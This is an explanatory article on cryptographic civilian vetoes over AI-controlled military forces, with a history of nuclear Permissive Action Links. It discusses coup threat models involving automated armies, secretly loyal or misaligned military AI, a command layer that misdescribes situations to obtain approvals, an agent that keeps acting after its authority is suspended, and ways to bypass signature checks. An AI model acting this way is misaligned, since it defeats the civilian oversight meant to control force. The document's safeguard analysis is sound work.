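# Cryptographic veto over AI-controlled military forces

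## What a cryptographic veto is and why automated forces raise the question

A cryptographic veto is a technical check that lets named civilians block a military machine's action by withholding or withdrawing a digital signature. A digital signature is a code that proves who approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. The machine may be a single armed drone or the software that directs hundreds of them. The veto is meant to address a problem of obedience in automated forces. Few people have set out how it would work, and there is no public record of an armed force using one for units under AI control.

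### Soldiers' refusal as an informal veto

Military command depends on people at every level doing what the level above tells them. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, gives the example of an order to take an island. Each level breaks the order into smaller ones for the level below, until one person steers a ship to a set of coordinates and another engages a target. But a unit can also question an order that does not fit what it sees on the ground, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. Torges regards this discretion as a safety valve for the rare case in which somebody higher up has gone wrong.

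In practice the margin works as an informal veto. A leader who wants to turn the army on a parliament needs many people to go along, and some may refuse. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, which also published Torges's article, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

Machines that carry out every order remove the possibility of refusal. Torges starts with the "loyal wingman", in which one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones that replace human pilots. The next step up is a lead drone that receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and divides the work among a swarm. If militaries replace people with machines at each level of command, one person ends up controlling a network that carries out every order, which is the single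 point of failure in Torges's title.

It is hard to say how much protection disappears. Torges himself limits soldiers' independent judgement to very narrow circumstances, and soldiers have carried out plenty of unlawful orders. Their refusal protects a country mainly because there are so many of them and a plotter cannot know in advance which ones will refuse, whereas a thousand drones with the same software will all refuse or all obey. Forethought adds that automation also removes the slowness of large bureaucracies, which has always limited what a leader could impose.

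The question has become practical in the United States. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Vincent (2026) obtained a 30 November memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability, as reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

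One way to restore the lost safeguard is to build machines that can refuse orders. Forethought favours more work on "law-following AI", which developers train to obey the law as well as their instructions. A cryptographic veto instead leaves the judgement with people and makes the machine's actions depend on their approval.

### Which civilians

Civilians would hold the veto because of the principle of civilian command, under which lawful non-military authorities, not the armed forces, decide whether and how a country uses force. Brooks (2025) notes in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* that in the American case "civilian" covers everyone outside the uniformed services, from the president to schoolchildren. The candidates for holding a veto are narrower (a president, a minister, a legislature, a court), but they can easily be on opposite sides. The US Constitution deliberately sets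 two of them against each other by making the president commander in chief and giving Congress the power to declare war and to raise, fund and regulate the forces.

The new American command is an example of this split. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president may create the command under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days, that the Senate must confirm its commander, and that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Vincent's report instead treats the creation of the command itself as something Congress must authorise. Under the November memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The president, members of Congress and the defense secretary are all civilians, so a rule that "civilians hold the key" would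 not settle which of them could stop the command's machines.

Civilian control of the military can therefore be complete while nobody checks the civilian in charge. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* points out that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, which is the extreme case. In a milder case, Brooks finds civilians firmly in control of the military after the dismissals of senior officers in 2025, but still sees democratic accountability in danger. She also observes that the CIA and private contractors now use force in ways that were once left to soldiers. A check built only into the armed forces' machines would not cover the CIA or the contractors.

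Another question is what a civilian key holder (a person or office that controls a secret key whose signature the machine requires) should decide. Brooks describes two classic positions. The political scientist Samuel Huntington wanted civilians to settle political and strategic questions and defer to officers on the use of force. The sociologist Morris Janowitz thought military decisions were inherently political and wanted civilians and officers to make them together. A key holder would sign the aims and outer limits of an operation on Huntington's view, and much more on Janowitz's. Either way, the key holder has to make a real choice. *Principals with Agency* (2022), a study of civilian deference to the military, argues that control is meaningful only if civilians choose independently and routinely, and it treats deference that comes from ignorance or lack of power as the most worrying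 kind. A minister who signs forty approvals a day from summaries the military wrote would be deferring in this way, however secure the cryptography.

### One order, step by step

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, in effect two very long numbers, that a computer generates together. The key holder keeps one secret, usually inside a chip that never reveals it, and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who needs it. To sign a message, a device combines the secret key with the text to produce a short code. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the code matches the text.

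A digital signature is useful because nobody knows a practical way to produce a code that passes the test without the secret key. The code also fits only one exact text, so changing a single digit makes the test fail. Forgers can copy an ink signature because it looks much the same on every page, but a digital signature copied from one order to another fails the test. The signature does not hide the order, which requires encryption as a separate step.

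Suppose a country's law requires approval from both the defence minister and a judge before a certain group of drones may use weapons. The military staff draft an order allowing drone group 7 to attack military vehicles in Area K between 06:00 and 12:00 on 14 March. They add a time stamp, 05:20 that morning, and a serial number, 412. An approval like this, which is limited in time, area and type of action and expires automatically, is called a mandate.

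The minister reads the order on the screen of a signing device and approves it. The device then computes a signature over the whole text, including the time stamp and serial number. The judge does the same on another device with a different key. The order, with both signatures attached, can travel by radio, by satellite or on a courier's memory stick, because checking the signatures does not depend on trusting the route.

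Technicians store the two public keys in each drone before it leaves the depot. When the order arrives, a checking module in the drone tests the minister's signature against the first key and the judge's against the second. It compares the drone's clock with the time stamp and the permitted hours, and confirms that the order's serial number, 412, is higher than that of the last order it accepted. If every test passes, the weapon unlocks for Area K until noon. Otherwise it stays locked, so a general who has the minister's signature but not the judge's cannot fire it.

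If an intruder intercepts the order and changes Area K to Area M, both signatures fail because they were computed from the original text, and the intruder cannot make new ones without the two secret keys. In a replay attack, the intruder instead records the unaltered order and transmits it again the next morning, hoping for a second strike. The signatures still pass, since the text is exactly what the minister and the judge signed. But the drone rejects the order because the permitted hours ended at noon the day before and it has already accepted number 412. The staff put the permitted hours and the order number inside the signed text to prevent such replays. For these checks to work, the drone also needs a clock that an enemy cannot reset and a memory that survives a loss of power.

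The example requires two out of two signatures. A threshold scheme, also called k-of-n, generalises this by letting any k of n key holders approve, such as any three of five.

The mathematics is the strongest part of the system, so an attacker would do better to work around it. Someone who replaces the stored public keys with their own can issue codes the drone will accept, and someone who reprograms the drone to skip the test doesn't need a key. A thief with the minister's device and PIN can produce a valid code, and so can a minister forced to do so at gunpoint.

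### Permission designs and stop designs

Order 412 uses a permission design, in which the machine takes no action covered by the rule until it receives a valid signature. In a stop design, the machine may act until it receives a valid order to stop. The stop order must also be signed, because otherwise the enemy could forge one.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that AI systems should need permission for high-stakes actions. When a system acts by default under human supervision, he argues, anything it finishes before the human can react has in practice happened without authority. He would put the check outside the AI model, at the point of action and preferably in hardware that the model does not control. The system would pause for a fixed time before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation came. Low-stakes and reversible steps, such as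 moving or collecting more sensor data, could go ahead freely. Oktenli is concerned with the commander's authority over the machine, whereas a civilian veto would use the same mechanism but give the keys to civilians.

Stop designs also rely on people to intervene late, which another article from the Modern War Institute calls the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information incomplete. Late permission has a similar weakness. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that by the time an AI system requests human approval for a particular strike, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. That is a reason to sign earlier, at the level of the mandate, though the key holder then knows less about what will happen.

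The designs differ most when the radio link fails. Suppose the enemy jams group 7's link at 08:00. Under the permission design, a drone that already holds order 412 can fight until noon and then has to stop, and a drone that never received the order cannot start. Jamming therefore gives the enemy a veto, and the link's owner has one too. Brooks recounts how Elon Musk kept Ukrainian forces from using his Starlink satellite service in a planned attack by declining to provide it in Crimea. Under the stop design, the jammed drones carry on because the minister's order to stop never reaches them. A commander who wants to ignore the minister can also block that order by switching off the receivers.

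Mandates soften the choice but do not remove it. With a six-hour mandate, the drones can fight through at most six hours of jamming, but a minister who changes their mind may be unable to stop out-of-contact drones for up to six hours. A longer mandate extends both periods.

Nuclear strategists have long called this trade-off the always/never dilemma, a phrase that War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits to the political scientist Peter Feaver. The weapon should always work when a legitimate authority orders its use, and never otherwise. Feaver (2017) explained in a statement on nuclear command that measures serving one goal tend to hurt the other. For example, giving lower ranks advance authority to fire may defeat an enemy's plan to strike first, but it also raises the risk that someone fires without authorisation or in confusion. Permissive Action Links, coded locks that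 made a stolen weapon unusable, served the "never" goal.

A permission design leans towards "never" and a stop design towards "always". The nuclear comparison is limited because nuclear weapons sit unused for decades, while a drone force may fight every day, so the drawbacks of a lock on drones would be felt daily. But one drone that wrongly stays on the ground matters far less than one missile that fails to launch in a nuclear war, so some failures on the "always" side are easier to accept.

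### Four threats

Torges lists three kinds of actor who could exploit concentrated control of an automated force: outside adversaries, insiders and misaligned AI systems. Whether a signature check would stop an insider depends on who holds the keys, so it helps to separate commanders from heads of government.

Signatures work best against an outsider who tries to send false orders. They protect less well against an intruder who gets into the drone's software beneath the check, or who deceives the AI model itself. Oktenli cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025 in which a state-linked actor persuaded a capable model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations. Oktenli's main reason for putting the check outside the model is that the model's own judgement of what it may do is a weak safeguard.

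The veto seems made to stop a rogue commander. If the minister and the judge hold the keys, a general cannot release the weapons alone unless the general's technicians can replace the stored keys or remove the checking module. But in most armed forces, the people who maintain the machines answer to generals.

A signature check can help or do harm when a head of government acts unlawfully. If the president holds the only key, the check makes his unlawful order impossible to forge and easy to verify, and no officer is in a position to block it. The signature proves who approved the order, but the checking module cannot test whether the order is lawful or wise. In the abstract of his article, Torges calls the authenticity of an order the integrity of command and its lawfulness and wisdom the soundness of command. He looks to a second party's consent, or to refusals lower in the chain of command,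 for soundness. A second signature therefore protects against a president only if it belongs to someone the president can neither dismiss nor command. Brooks's list of the officers removed in early 2025 includes the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, so a key held in an office of that kind would have changed hands within weeks.

The rule requiring the signature is open to the same pressure. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and the government could rescind it at any time. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026) reports that in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days so that AI respects the chain of command. That wording guards against a rogue commander but places no new limit on the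 president, who heads the chain.

An AI system that does not follow its orders is the hardest of the four to classify. If the check sits between the model and the weapon, and the model cannot alter it, a drone without a mandate cannot fire, whatever its software computes. But the check cannot prevent errors within a valid mandate. If a drone mistakes a bus for a military vehicle in Area K at 09:00, it has two valid signatures and can fire. Testing the model beforehand would help, but Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that arms control methods were developed around physical measurements of missiles and cannot confirm how a model will behave.

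Trouble can also start in the command layer, the AI systems that turn high-level orders into tasks for many machines. Oktenli warns that a sequence of steps can cause harm even if each step looks harmless, and a check that examines each action separately will pass them all. If the command layer also drafts the orders and writes the summaries that the minister and the judge read, a faulty system can get both signatures by describing the situation wrongly, and every drone will accept the signed orders.

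## Proposals for automated forces, 2024 to 2026

Most published proposals for keeping an automated army out of a coup would change which orders the machines will carry out or how many people it takes to command them. Cryptography plays a small part in these proposals, and the people who would hold a check on the army are not always civilians.

### Rules that rivals approve together

In July 2024, Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of life with superhuman AI, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast how hard it will be to prevent coups once armies and police depend on AI. His remedy, in outline, is to build AI forces that refuse to join a coup. Rival institutions would jointly audit the forces, and a supermajority would have to approve the rules they follow.

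Shulman thinks AI could be more transparent than people are, so that rivals could check how a system works and prove it to one another. Inspectors could test thousands of times what a model would do if the president closed parliament, which they can't do with a general. He also sees why people might distrust the result, and gives the example of a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets advice that suits OpenAI. An opposition party has the same reason to doubt an army whose AI the government ordered, and would trust an audit more if its own experts took part.

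The supermajority would vote on rules long before anyone gives an order. If two thirds of parliament must agree to any change, a president with a bare majority cannot rewrite the rules just before a coup, and no judge has to approve individual orders at short notice. But the vote cannot stop an unwise operation that the rules allow. The protection also depends entirely on the machines following the rules.

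### Nobody in command of enough machines

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the routes to such a coup one by one. Shulman was one of its reviewers, and Forethought later published Torges's article, so the three proposals come from a small circle and their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

The paper concerns AI far more capable than any available when it was written, able to outdo top experts at weapons design and hacking and to run robots that fully replace soldiers. It describes four ways military AI could bring about a coup. The machines might openly obey one leader, or secretly obey somebody else, such as the head of the company that trained them. A hacker might take over many of them at once. Or somebody might use advanced AI to design and build a private force before anyone noticed.

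Requiring a second signature would help most when the machines openly obey one leader. If the machines were secretly loyal to someone, it would help only if the company that trained the model did not also build the signature check. It would do nothing about a private force, because the owner would leave the check out.

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Its central rule is therefore that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and it suggests two ways to ensure this. Lower-ranking officers could each control their own small group of machines, so that a general could command large numbers only through them. Alternatively, large groups of machines could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved,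 with more approvers required for bigger changes in strategic objectives. Courts might also be able to veto unlawful orders.

The court's veto is close to a civilian veto, but Forethought does not explain how the machines would detect the court's ruling. One way would be to give the court a key, like the judge's in the example of order 412.

Reserving the largest number of approvers for the largest decisions also helps approvers stay attentive, because people who approve things all day stop paying attention. *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It stopped often, with error messages that rarely meant anything, and its operators got used to pressing P to continue, dozens or even hundreds of times a day. They did the same when the software really did fail,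 and six overdose accidents followed, three of them fatal. A judge who signs a few orders a month, each covering a whole operation, is more likely to read them.

Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote, human-controlled off-switch, hard-coded so that it does not depend on what a neural network has learned. This is a stop design, which is useful only if the command reaches every machine. In a hypothetical case from Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen shows the suspension, but a software agent with work delegated by the system keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The op-ed proposes that defence programmes demonstrate under stress that they can withdraw authority from every delegated process, and keep independent records that confirm it. A minister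 who stops a drone force would likewise need confirmation from the drones, since the command layer might report a stop that never reached them.

An off-switch can also help someone carry out a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president hacks the army's machines, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. If he held the off-switch, he could disable the units he feared without hacking them. Requiring several signatures for a stop order would prevent this, but it would also slow the stop in a real emergency.

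### Torges's three safeguards

Torges argues that the risk depends on how few nodes (the people or machines that pass orders on) control a decisive share of the force, and that by default this number falls each time a machine replaces a person. Suppose a plotter needs half of an army's 10,000 drones. If 1,000 officers direct ten drones each, the plotter has to win over 500 officers, but if five officers direct 2,000 each, three are enough. The risk therefore rises well before an army is fully automated.

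He expects armies to automate anyway, because they want more capability at lower cost and because a country whose rival automates may feel forced to follow. Automation has already reached headquarters. *The Machine Staff*, published by War on the Rocks, reports that an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 drew up courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The supplier had cleaned up the data beforehand and the trial lasted only two weeks, so the gap may be smaller in real operations. The Pentagon's Agent Network, which started in June 2026, already turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds, though it leaves the choice of targets to people. A headquarters with fewer planners also has fewer people who might question a plan.

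Torges takes his safeguards from nuclear command, where a few people have long controlled overwhelming force. He calls them integrity of command, containment and soundness of command.

Torges puts cryptographic authentication under integrity of command, along with protection for the systems that carry orders. Most military cryptography is used to make sure that orders are genuine.

Containment keeps a single failure from affecting the whole force. An army can limit how much of the force any one node can reach, and avoid giving all its machines the same vulnerability. In the army with five officers, a hacker who takes over one officer's systems gets 2,000 of the 10,000 drones, unless they all run the same faulty software.

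A civilian veto belongs under soundness of command, because its purpose is to stop an order that does come from the person entitled to give it.

The mathematics is the same whether it serves integrity or soundness, so the protection depends on who holds the second key. A key held by the general's deputy guards mainly against theft of the general's key, while one held by a judge also guards against misuse by the general.

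A cryptographic veto held by civilians therefore combines parts found separately in these proposals. Shulman proposes that a supermajority approve rules for the machines, but he does not propose signing orders. Forethought proposes approval by several officials and possibly a court's veto, but no keys or signatures for orders. In his abstract, Torges lists cryptography under integrity and a second party's consent under soundness, but does not specify that the second party should be a civilian. Oktenli's check is the closest to such a veto in its engineering, but he wants it to protect the commander's authority.

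### Who would agree to a second key

Torges's most useful argument is that commanders have less incentive to accept checks on soundness than to accept integrity or containment. Commanders have good reason to want integrity, because a force that accepts forged orders can turn on its own side. They also have reason to want containment, because it limits what a hacker or a misaligned system can take from them. But a check on soundness makes a difference only when it blocks something the commander wants to do, and the commander typically has to agree before anyone can introduce it.

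If he is right, armies will tend to adopt excellent authentication without requiring a second key. That would protect them well against outsiders but make a coup from the top easier. American nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they have coded locks but the president alone is entitled to order their use.

The argument depends on who counts as the commander. Generals would see a key held by the president as an unwelcome restriction, while the president would see it as a way to control them. A president should therefore be glad to install a veto over the army but reluctant to accept one over himself.

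Containment serves a president's interests somewhat less well than Torges suggests. A limit on how many drones a colonel can reach protects the president, but a limit on every node, including the top one, also restricts him, and he can be expected to resist it for the same reasons he would resist a second key.

Forethought is more hopeful that safeguards would restrain leaders. It accepts that a determined leader could remove many of them, but argues that some would-be dictators are opportunists who would act only if given an easy chance, and that even removable safeguards would deter many of these. It adds that as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have an interest in preventing anyone from doing so. It also expects low-cost safeguards to last longer, because a leader will find it harder to justify scrapping them.

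These arguments are strongest before the automated army exists, because a president who already commands one knows that they benefit from having no second key. A veto is also unlikely to be left in place simply because it causes little trouble, since it can delay a lawful operation on any day of a war. The best time to insist on it is probably when the armed forces need money from a legislature to buy the automated forces, because the legislature can make the second key a condition of funding.

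### Machines that refuse

The most direct replacement for soldiers' refusal is a machine that also refuses, which is the aim of the "law-following AI" that Forethought favours and part of Shulman's remedy. Unlike a veto, such a machine needs no radio link and works when the key holders are asleep or dead. It can also judge each action as it happens, whereas the judge who signed order 412 at 05:20 cannot see what a drone is about to hit at 09:00.

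But the machine needs a definition of an unlawful order, and in a coup people disagree about what the law is. A president and a speaker of parliament might dispute, for example, whether an emergency decree is valid. Forethought finds a danger in each of several ways of settling such cases. If the machine follows what the people who wrote its rules meant, they gain power over it, perhaps through intentions that nobody else could find in the text. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. Courts are safe today partly because an army would be unlikely to support a court that gave itself the powers of government. If the machine interprets the law itself, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought's firmest advice is to test the machines and their rules on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

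Theo Lipsky, an American army officer who teaches at West Point, compares the US Constitution with the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models. Lebanon24's *مَن يملك قرار الحرب عندما تدخل خوارزميات الشركات إلى الجيوش؟* summarises his War on the Rocks article in Arabic. Lipsky finds many values and principles in the company's document, but not the strict rules and division of powers in the American one. A machine could have admirable values and still lack a rule for deciding whether the president or Congress has the last word on a deployment. He suggests that the Pentagon could build operating instructions that reflect constitutional and military rules into existing systems. More ambitiously, officers and AI companies could write a framework together and train military models on it from the start.

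A judge with a key would face the same hard legal questions but could only withhold a signature. A mistaken or corrupt judge could ground the drones, which could be disastrous in a war, but could not order them to attack. A court would have much more power over an army that obeys its reading of the law, because it could rule that the law requires an attack.

Retraining could also undo a machine's refusals. Forethought warns that any fine-tuning, or further training, could produce a model that breaks its original rules, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time. As one precaution, it proposes that trusted people store a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole model, in several places and check the model against it later. If anyone has altered the model, the code will no longer match.

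Signing that fingerprint could restrict which models drones run, although Forethought doesn't propose this. The government, the opposition and a court could audit a model together and each sign its fingerprint. If every drone refused to run a model without all three signatures, each signatory would hold a cryptographic veto over changes to the army's software. Combined with Shulman's idea, this would mean that a president could not quietly replace the rules parliament had approved, at least while the module that checks the signatures stayed intact.

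A matching fingerprint proves only that the drone is running the model the auditors examined, and they may have missed something. Forethought thinks a secret loyalty could be extremely hard to detect, and wants auditors to have the model's internals, its training data and ideally the training code with a detailed history of changes. It is unclear whether even that would expose a skilled saboteur. The module that checks signatures is much easier to inspect because it does one small, fixed task. A veto can therefore still work when the training has gone wrong, which seems the best reason to want one even in an army whose machines have learned to refuse.

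### Dividing the force

A country can also make a coup harder by ensuring that no plotter controls enough of its forces. This does not require anyone to judge whether an order is lawful. Forethought's proposed small groups under separate officers would work this way, as would Torges's containment if it applied to commanders as well as hackers.

How much this helps depends on what the other units do. Suppose ten officers command equal parts of a force, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of joining a plot. The chance that at least six join, giving the plotter a majority, is about 5 percent. If three are enough because the others stand aside, the chance rises to about 62 percent. The real risk could be higher still, since a leader who appoints all ten officers can choose ones likely to agree.

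Some rulers have set up presidential guards, militias or militarised police to resist a coup by the regular army, a practice that political scientists call counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who did this. But resentment in the regular army could provoke new attempts, and an armed rival gave both sides a reason to keep fighting, so a coup could grow into a civil war.

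De Bruin's evidence is about human forces, and automation could change the result in either direction. Machines do not resent a better-equipped guard, although their officers might. Some soldiers hesitate to fire on their compatriots, which can stop a confrontation from escalating, but machines under rival commanders would not hesitate unless designed to. A divided robotic force might defeat more coups, and the failed ones might kill more people.

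Counterbalancing also serves rulers, which helps explain why they adopt it willingly. A president who commands both the army and the guard can send the same unlawful order to each. Dividing the force stops that order only if some officers in the chain of command refuse it, and automation may already have removed them.

Buying from several suppliers addresses a different threat, secret loyalties. If one company has sabotaged its machines, the others' machines can still resist. Forethought points out that this protection may fail if all the suppliers use AI from a single developer to design their products, because that developer could then subvert all the machines. It therefore wants the suppliers to use AI from several developers.

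A cryptographic veto has the same problem. It lets a country avoid the risk of setting its own forces against each other, because the key holders can keep every unit's weapons locked. But if every drone carries the same checking module, one flaw could unlock the entire force at once. An army that wanted the benefits of both would need several independently designed modules, and people outside a single chain of command to maintain them.

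## Permissive Action Links, the code locks on American nuclear weapons

The United States has used a device that resembles a cryptographic veto for more than sixty years. A Permissive Action Link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming it without the right code. Like the checking module in a drone, it is meant to ensure that having a weapon is not enough to use it. Building the lock was easier than deciding who should keep the codes. The air force also had a similar lock on its missiles, but a former launch officer says it was ineffective for years.

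### Weapons on allied runways

In the late 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear weapons with the forces of its NATO allies. Congress understood American law to require that the United States keep custody of the weapons until war broke out, so American soldiers guarded them while allied crews operated the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. At the end of 1960 five members of Congress inspected this arrangement at more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey.

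The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), the congressional body that oversaw nuclear weapons, sent the group's findings to President Kennedy in February 1961. In a covering letter, Chet Holifield, who had led the group, called the custody system "fictional" and warned of unauthorised use and accidental detonation. He also complained that the Defense Department had not given the committee legally required information about these arrangements.

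Harold Agnew, a senior scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, travelled with the group and later said that at one airbase he had noticed German fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear weapons that the German pilots in effect controlled. According to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, he asked the young American guarding them what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to disable the weapons by shooting at them. In the version in *Greetings from Los Alamos*, on the blog Arms Control Wonk, the aircraft may have been Turkish and the guard was an 18-year-old with a carbine, though the blogger admits that the exact details are hazy. Agnew was speaking from memory many years later, but Holifield's letter, written within a few months of the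 trip, supports the general picture.

The guard was a crude stop design, since the aircraft could leave unless he intervened. Apart from such guards, the main protection was an order forbidding commanders to fire nuclear weapons, or make final preparations to, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints a collection of declassified documents, describes a review of these arrangements by a task force under General Earle Partridge. Partridge thought the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control, but he recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing those assigned to allied forces. According to OpEdNews, members of the joint committee went further, questioning whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied aircraft.

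### Kennedy's order

Agnew thought a coded switch inside each weapon would solve much of the custody problem, and he took an early version to a closed hearing of the joint committee. Two custodians connected a decoder to the weapon by cable and turned its knobs to a four-digit code. Each man knew only part of the code, which made this a two-of-two threshold scheme. Sandia, the laboratory that engineers much of an American nuclear weapon apart from its explosive core, developed the locks. Agnew worked on them with Don Cotter of Sandia, and he talks about the military's opposition in *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (Palevsky, 2005).

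On 6 June 1962 Kennedy committed the government to buying the locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The order, National Security Action Memorandum 160, survives with its technical annex as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wrote the annex. He listed four things that a lock might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

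1. stopping a single psychotic individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirement of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
4. making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing rules already met the first aim, at least partly. The fourth could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He believed the available equipment would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter the forces holding the weapons from using them without authorization.

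He offered Kennedy five programmes. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and cost about $3 million. Covering every weapon assigned to allied forces would have cost about $10 million. Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million, which added the weapons of American units in Europe, including those based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Because he passed over the cheaper option of locking only the allies' weapons, he evidently wanted a lock on his own forces as well.

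Sandia National Laboratories' description of its documentary film *Always/Never* instead presents the locks as a practical way to improve presidential control. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has researched PALs, argues that the government mainly wanted to keep control of weapons physically in allied hands. His message to a cryptography mailing list, *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), adds that the locks also guarded against two risks with the small nuclear weapons NATO placed close to the West German border. Soviet-led troops might overrun them in the first days of a war, or a desperate junior officer might fire one without permission.

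Bellovin also says that France set off one of its own bombs, nominally as a test, before rebellious generals in Algeria could get hold of it. If the government could have locked the bomb remotely, it would have had less reason to rush the detonation.

The National Security Council gave the programme the highest national priority in March 1963, and Wiesner estimated that the last locks would be in place by August 1964. But in 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some tactical weapons, the short-range ones meant for the battlefield, still had no PALs, and the armed forces needed two more years to finish fitting them.

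### How the lock works

A PAL interrupts arming, so the weapon cannot produce a nuclear explosion until somebody enters the right code, whatever the rest of its equipment does. The lock allows only a limited number of wrong codes, so a thief cannot try every combination. Engineers also place it deep inside the weapon, behind barriers against tampering, and some later versions can make the weapon useless if somebody interferes with the lock. A weapons designer quoted in Bellovin (2004), *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, compared bypassing a PAL to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

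The codes are kept away from the weapon, and the strength of the control depends on who holds them. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the numbers. If circumstances demanded it, the president could release them to the American officer guarding the weapon in the field, and the weapon would then be exactly as ready, and as loosely controlled, as before the lock was installed. The lock makes control possible, but a decision about who holds the code can tighten that control or give it up within minutes. Wiesner wanted an electronic lock built into every future weapon so that the option would always exist.

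A PAL code differs from the signatures on order 412 in two ways. First, it is a shared secret, so anybody who learns it can unlock the weapon, and the lock cannot identify who entered it. By contrast, someone who takes apart a drone that stores only a public key learns nothing useful. Second, the early codes did not specify a place, time or target. The minister and the judge approved attacks in Area K until noon, whereas a PAL code only makes the weapon usable. This is one reason protection weakens once a war has started. War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorised use before the president authorises any, and that the danger is worse after a first limited strike.

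### Eight zeros

The air force objected that a missile crew with a genuine launch order but no valid code could be left unable to fire while the enemy's warheads arrived. Distrust also contributed to its opposition. According to Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, senior generals regarded Kennedy as too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them.

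Wiesner's answer to the practical objection was that nuclear forces already needed an order from above to fire, so wherever a commander could transmit a "go" order, someone could also transmit the unlocking number. He admitted that this could become complicated if different weapons had different numbers or if a distant headquarters held them.

The best-known dispute about whether the air force accepted this concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in silos in the United States. Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover the Minuteman because it applied only to weapons for NATO. In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision until a feasibility study was ready. The missiles eventually got a coded lock, but Bellovin points out that it was not strictly a PAL, since it controlled the launcher, not the bomb. It also had a different purpose,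 which was to control the crews in the bunkers, while senior officers had access to the codes.

Bruce Blair was one of those crew members. He served in the air force from 1972 to 1974, and according to the National Park Service's biography of him, his bunker controlled ten missiles and had backup responsibility for forty more. He became a researcher and a campaigner for abolishing nuclear weapons. In the column *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the locks to eight zeros. He wrote that the checklist told crews to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. When Blair described this to Robert McNamara, who as defense secretary had insisted on the locks, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

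When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story, the military rejected it, answering that nobody had ever enabled a Minuteman with a code of eight zeros, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The blog Commonplace Facts (2020) reports that the military also said launching takes two separate steps, enabling the missile and then commanding it to launch from two control centres, with codes that the centres do not store.

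Blair (2015) responded with documents. The Minuteman manual in force in June 1973 instructs crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. A crew member only had to turn a switch. The March 1978 manual is the first in a series going back to 1962 to mention an unlock code, and it adds a step for entering one. Blair says the military's reply described the later equipment as if it had always been there.

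His most important piece of evidence is Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, written at the time and since declassified. Its historian explained that the command needed to end the control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. A new panel would then enable the missiles only after the crew received a code from outside in the launch message.

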